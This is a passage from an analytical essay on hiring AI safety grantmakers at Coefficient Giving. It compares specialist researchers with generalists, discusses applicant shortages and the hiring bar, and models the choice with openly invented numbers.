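Counting Coefficient Giving's own grants could test a specialist's effect more directly. If Mendel's colleague is right, interpretability and theory should have made up a larger share of the team's technical grants after Mendel joined in November 2024 than before.

The number of grants or dollars alone would show very little about a specialist's effect, because the team's headcount and its grants both roughly tripled within a year, according to Mendel's post. Suppose the two areas received $8 million of the $40 million that the team gave in 2024, and $28 million of $140 million in 2025. They would have gained $20 million, but their share would have stayed at 20%. If they had instead received $42 million in 2025, their share would have risen to 30%, and a specialist's arrival might explain the extra $14 million.

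Mendel's effect would be hard to separate from that of the 2025 call for proposals, which would have attracted interpretability researchers whoever was on the staff. But Mendel helped write the call's guide to research areas, so controlling for the call would also remove part of what a specialist contributes. A fairer method would compare interpretability and theory with other areas in the same call where the team hadn't gained a specialist.

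Researchers may have become more interested in interpretability for unrelated reasons, and a single large grant could move the shares by several percentage points. Max Nadeau, who had also worked on interpretability, was there both before and after. Someone would also have to sort the grants by topic, preferably without seeing their dates, since a probe that detects deception could count as interpretability or as a safeguard.

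The most informative figure might be the number of first-time grantees in each area. A rise would suggest that a specialist finds new researchers and doesn't just give more money to familiar ones. Mendel appears to have moved to another team, which allows a second comparison. If he no longer works on theory grants and nobody with similar knowledge has replaced him, their share should fall again.

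Even a clear change in the mix of grants wouldn't show that the extra grants were good. For example, anyone who thinks interpretability already gets too much money would object to funding more of it.

### What each kind of officer is likely to miss

#### Unfamiliar technical directions

Researchers and generalists will probably both reject good ideas for being strange. The closest experts at the medical school were no more favorable to very novel proposals than the most distant experts were, so a funder can't expect to solve this by hiring specialists. A researcher is also an outsider in most areas. An interpretability specialist, for example, may know little more than a well-read generalist about how thousands of AI agents might bargain with each other.

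A generalist is more likely to be drawn to such a proposal at first but then drop it after failing to explain it to a manager. Either officer could consider the highest reviewer score as well as the average, as ARPA-E's directors do. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2017, when one reviewer's enthusiasm helped persuade it to give MIRI more money.

#### Rivals to the officer's own approach

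Researchers may be less hostile to rivals than people fear. Li found that reviewers on balance favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, even though they could have marked them down as competitors. Neither study measured how reviewers treat people who work on the same problem with a competing method, which is the case that worries critics of AI safety funders.

An officer's background could do harm indirectly. Suppose an officer who has spent years working on probes finds six good probe projects and commits most of the budget and their own time to them. If a group that wants to monitor what a model writes while it reasons then applies, the officer may think well of the group and still leave it waiting.

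Generalists have no research method of their own to protect, but they rely on advisers who do. If an officer doesn't know that an adviser has taken a side in a dispute, the officer may mistake a partisan opinion for a neutral one.

#### Applicants outside the network

Li's measure of closeness depends on whose work the reviewer already knew, so her results are partly about networks. In an interview with the American Economic Association, she worried that a field that looks like a club might discourage minority students or students from rural institutions from entering it. Her estimate of a 3% loss in quality doesn't include the work of people who never applied.

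A researcher's network is usually deep in one subfield, while a generalist's is wider but contains fewer people who can vouch for a technical idea. An unknown applicant probably has a better chance with a researcher in the right area, who can judge the work directly. A generalist has to rely more on referees, and the applicant may not know anyone the funder trusts. Funders could remove names from the first short description of a project, as the medical school did, and ask about the team afterwards, but this wouldn't work for an organisation whose main asset is its founder.

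#### Organisations whose value isn't technical

ARPA-E's reviewers scored each proposal on its scientific merit, its likely impact, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The scores for merit and impact predicted which proposals the program directors chose, but the scores for the team and management plan had little or no relationship with their choices. This may be because most of the teams were good enough. But the directors were technical people choosing among technical projects, and an officer who chose grants the same way could easily undervalue an organisation that needs good management more than a clever idea.

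MATS grew out of a small student project that had no experiment of its own for a researcher to evaluate. Its value depended on whether the students could recruit good people and keep it running. On large grants, Mendel can leave such questions to a generalist, but when a small grant has only one investigator, there may be nobody else to ask.

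## Whether to hire a generalist or leave the post empty

A funder that would prefer a researcher may not be able to hire one. In *AMA*, Luke Muehlhauser attributed the gap in Open Philanthropy's technical team after 2021 to how few technical people wanted to make grants. When no suitable researcher applies, the funder can hire someone else or keep looking while some of its money stays unspent.

### How many people apply

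On 20 October 2023, just under three weeks before that year's hiring round closed, the technical team had 53 applicants for its four advertised roles. The governance team had about twice as many for three. Eli Rose of the capacity-building team, who gave the count, cautioned that many people apply close to the deadline. One of the four technical roles was for an executive assistant, so probably fewer than 53 people wanted to make grants or do research. Rose expected AI companies to attract many more applicants for similar safety jobs, partly because researchers are more aware of those jobs and partly because they pay more. The funder planned a separate pay scale for technical staff, which could help with pay but not with awareness.

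Jake Mendel was the only candidate left when he got his offer about a year later. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he wrote that his team wanted three or four more grantmakers from the November 2025 round, but that it was far from obvious they would find enough qualified applicants. He says most people who could succeed in research don't want to leave it, and many others who know the field well are settled in their jobs.

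A shortage of researchers doesn't fully explain the empty posts. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a hiring round by a week because, as Muehlhauser wrote, it had received too few applications. That round was mostly for generalists, so a funder that stops asking for researchers can still run short of candidates.

In June a pseudonymous commenter posted what they said was a rejection email from the same round, which put the number of applications at over 1,500. The email is unconfirmed, but if it is genuine, the funder had up to 150 applications for each of the ten or more posts it wanted to fill. The likelier reason it extended the deadline is that it had plenty of applications but not enough good ones, though another commenter suspected it wanted to make its acceptance rate look more impressive. Hazell says the funder has little trouble attracting bright young people,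 but experienced people who can manage others and set a strategy are much scarcer. If that was the problem, "too few applications" was a misleading description of it. Scott Alexander wrote that he no longer urges suitable friends to answer such appeals, because organisations ask for help and then reject thousands of very smart people. A funder that exaggerates its shortage may therefore end up with fewer suitable applicants.

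### What an empty post costs

Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the funder hires one fewer person, he wrote, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, and regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody had time for them. In a Coefficient Giving (2026) staff feature from August, Darius Meissner, chief of staff for its work on catastrophic risks, described a constant supply of projects that nearly everyone considered valuable but nobody had time to carry out.

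All three were recruiting for grantmaking jobs when they wrote this, and not everyone agreed. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, estimated that the field had about 28 full-time workers for every grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ordinary size. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, so the number already there is a poor measure of the work. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if a funder has more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

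His objection affects whom the funder should hire. If good proposals are waiting, the funder loses something every month that nobody reads them, but if there are few good proposals, it needs an officer who can create projects.

The funder also still has the unspent money a year later. Delay does a lot of harm when an applicant takes another job in the meantime, or when the work has to be finished before a certain kind of AI system arrives. It does much less harm when the same people would do the same project a year later.

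### The hiring bar

Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* explains how a round with many applicants can end without a hire. Candidates generally advance only if they reach a preset standard on the anonymised work test, however they compare with the other applicants. Rose had seen rounds end with no hires, and he thought that in others his team would have hired nobody if the top one to three candidates had disappeared. Muehlhauser said much the same of about four rounds he had run.

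Robi Rahman, a commenter, asked Muehlhauser why the funder didn't make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but that it doesn't hire people below its bar, partly because managers' time is also scarce. Hazell said that funders are cautious about giving someone influence over so much money when that person's judgment is hard to check. Rose thought that the bar is higher for a team still unsure of its strategy, because its members' work may change and they therefore need a wide variety of skills. Mendel wrote that seriously lowering the bar would have "diffuse long-term negative effects", but didn't describe them.

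The same people doubt that the hiring bar is right. Mendel expected his team to lower it slightly and conceded that "perhaps we're making the wrong tradeoffs here". Rose's best guess, which he called unconfident, was that it had been somewhat too high. Hazell thinks the funder has probably erred by hiring too slowly and may still be doing so. Their views are fairly good evidence because all three had seen the hiring from inside. However, they could see the work that went undone but not the damage that rejected candidates would have caused.

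One critic replied that managers' time seemed a poor reason to leave millions of dollars idle, and feared that some staff were vain about whom they worked with. Rough arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose a manager who could move $50 million a year spends a fifth of their time supervising a new officer who moves $30 million. The manager then moves $10 million less, while the officer adds $30 million. If idle money does no good, the hire is worthwhile as long as the officer's grants do at least a third as much good per dollar as the manager's. Rahman suggested hiring more managers, but Hazell says they are the hardest people to find.

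Arguments about the hiring bar often fail to distinguish weak candidates from strong generalists. A weak candidate needs a lot of supervision and may never become good at the job, while a strong generalist can have excellent judgment and work independently but still misjudge whether an experiment will show what the applicant claims. The case for keeping the bar high mostly concerns weak candidates. Whether to hire a strong generalist depends on how much worse their grants would be than a researcher's, and whether the funder is likely to find a researcher.

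### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose proposal quality is normally distributed, and a program officer funds the tenth of proposals they rate highest. One candidate's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and the other's have a correlation of 0.3. Both correlations are invented, and nobody has measured them for researchers and generalists at an AI safety funder.

In a normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. An officer who could see true quality perfectly would do that well. A less accurate officer gets a share of it equal to the correlation:

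average quality of a grant = correlation × 1.755

The better judge's grants therefore average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean of the pool, and the weaker judge's 0.53. The weaker judge could reach 0.88 by choosing from more proposals, but would have to fund only about the top 0.45%. Making the same number of grants would then take a pool about 22 times as large. If the better judge picks ten grants from 100 proposals, the weaker one needs about 2,200.

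Now suppose the funder can hire the weaker judge today or the better judge in a year. The money has other uses, such as larger grants to organisations the funder already supports, so a grant's value here means how much more good it does than the same money would do elsewhere. If a year's delay destroys a fraction *d* of that value, and the average proposal is exactly as good as the alternative, hiring now wins when

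0.53 > 0.88 × (1 − *d*)

which is true when *d* is more than 40%. The result changes quickly if the average proposal is worse than the alternative.

| Average proposal, compared with the alternative use | Weaker judge's average grant | Better judge's average grant | Hiring now wins if a year's delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.53 | +0.88 | More than 40% |
| 0.3 standard deviations worse | +0.23 | +0.58 | More than 61% |
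| 0.6 standard deviations worse | −0.07 | +0.28 | No delay is costly enough |

In the last row, the weaker judge's grants do slightly less good than the money would have done elsewhere. An officer who knew how unreliable their estimates were could avoid this by being stricter. If the weaker judge funded only the top 2%, the average grant would be worth about 0.13 standard deviations more than the alternative, but there would be only a fifth as many grants.

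The table favors waiting in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that the search for a better judge fails. If the money would then go to the alternative, and the average proposal is worth the same as the alternative, waiting is worthwhile only if the search has at least a 60% chance of success, even if the delay does no harm. A funder that came down to its last candidate in one round and doubted it could fill its posts in the next shouldn't be very confident that its chances are that good.

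Hiring a generalist also doesn't usually stop a funder from hiring a researcher later. If the funder can afford both salaries, the generalist can start on the queue of applications while the search for a researcher continues. The funder loses some of its managers' time and the chance to make better use of any money the generalist wastes.

The gap between the two officers' judgment matters more than how good either of them is. In the table's first row, only the ratio of their correlations matters. If the correlations were 0.2 and 0.15, both officers would make much worse grants, but a delay that reduced the grants' value by more than 25% would still justify hiring the generalist now. Experts predicted research outcomes poorly in most of the studies described earlier, so low correlations with a small gap are quite possible.

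But the example also gives both officers the same proposals, which is unfair to the researcher if Mendel is right that officers do the most good by drawing out better ones. The better judge's advantage in the example is 0.35 standard deviations per grant. That advantage would double if the researcher also improved the average proposal by that much, but it could disappear if the generalist were better at finding founders and improving their plans.

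### If a few proposals are worth far more than the rest

Quality probably doesn't follow a bell curve. In arguing for breadth, Holden Karnofsky supposed that 10% of grants might produce 90% of the impact. We can apply the same split to the proposals in the example by using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve and a few values are enormous. The two judges' estimates now correlate at 0.5 and 0.3 with that logarithm.

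The better judge's chosen tenth then contains half of all the value in the pool, and the weaker judge's contains about 30%, so their grants are worth five and three times as much as the average proposal, respectively. If the average proposal is again as good as the alternative, a year's delay has to cause a loss of more than about 49% for hiring now to be better, compared with 40% under the bell curve. Accuracy is somewhat more valuable here because missing one of the best proposals loses so much value.

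But a wider search is now much more practical, because the weaker judge needs a pool only about five times as large to match the better one, instead of 22 times. A funder might manage that by opening new areas and advertising its calls more widely, but few could find and read 22 times as many proposals. So Karnofsky's claim that breadth can be worth more than fine distinctions is weak if proposals differ moderately, and much stronger if a few are extraordinary.

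Even then, the officer has to read 500 proposals to choose ten, and the additional 400 have to be as good on average as the first 100. The additional proposals may well be worse, since the people easiest to reach are often those who already know the field. The example also leaves out grants that do great harm, for instance by helping to make dangerous systems more capable. If some grants would do as much harm as the successes do good, a wider search will bring in more proposals for them, and a weak judge will fund some.

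### Ways to avoid the choice

A funder can try people out before it decides. Coefficient Giving takes fellows onto its technical team through MATS. They help lead investigations, pitch neglected research to possible grantees and plan new projects, sometimes including whole organisations. They have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker, and their mentors include former researchers and generalists. A funder can learn far more about someone's judgment from a fellowship than from a work test, but the fellowship also takes up the time of officers who are already too busy.

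Peter Slattery, in the comments under Muehlhauser's post, proposed a more gradual path into the job. People would begin with very small grants or part-time work, and those who did well would get larger budgets and eventually full-time jobs. The funder could offer this start to applicants who narrowly missed its bar, and could also look for people with a record of accurate forecasts. This would produce the evidence that hiring rounds lack, though slowly, because it can take years to see whether a grant went well. Another commenter, writing about a different suggestion, pointed out that legal and administrative costs depend on the number of grants and hardly at all on their size. A beginner with $200,000 might therefore cost the funder less by making four grants than by making forty.

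Researchers could also recommend grants part time. They wouldn't have to leave research, which addresses Mendel's main explanation for the shortage. In the example, a part-time judge with a correlation of 0.5 who starts today is better than either full-time candidate, at least for the proposals the judge has time to read. Many of the people Coefficient Giving's critic suggested to it would welcome part-time work, but Manifund's experience with regrantors suggests that busy researchers put their own work first. A researcher who recommends grants part time is also unlikely to spend months looking for a founder, and may work alongside applicants. One commenter noted that part-time outside reviewers are standard in other fields, but thought it might be hard to find AI specialists who were truly independent.

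Pairing a specialist with a generalist, as Mendel does on large grants, relies less on the goodwill of people with other jobs. Suppose a large grant takes 60 hours to investigate, with 20 spent on the research and 40 on the leadership, budget and references. In 600 hours, a specialist could investigate ten such grants alone, or 30 if generalists did the non-technical work, with equally good technical judgment on each. Coefficient Giving has divided the work further by advertising for recruiters to help its program teams find founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* predicted that the difficulty would be getting enough qualified people to apply for those posts as well.

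Pairing a generalist with a specialist works only if the funder already has a specialist in the right area. Coefficient Giving's technical team has several researchers, so a strong generalist hired into an empty post could free up their time at once and would rarely have to judge an experiment alone. The same person would be much less useful to a new funder with no technical staff, because they would depend on outside advisers from the first grant.
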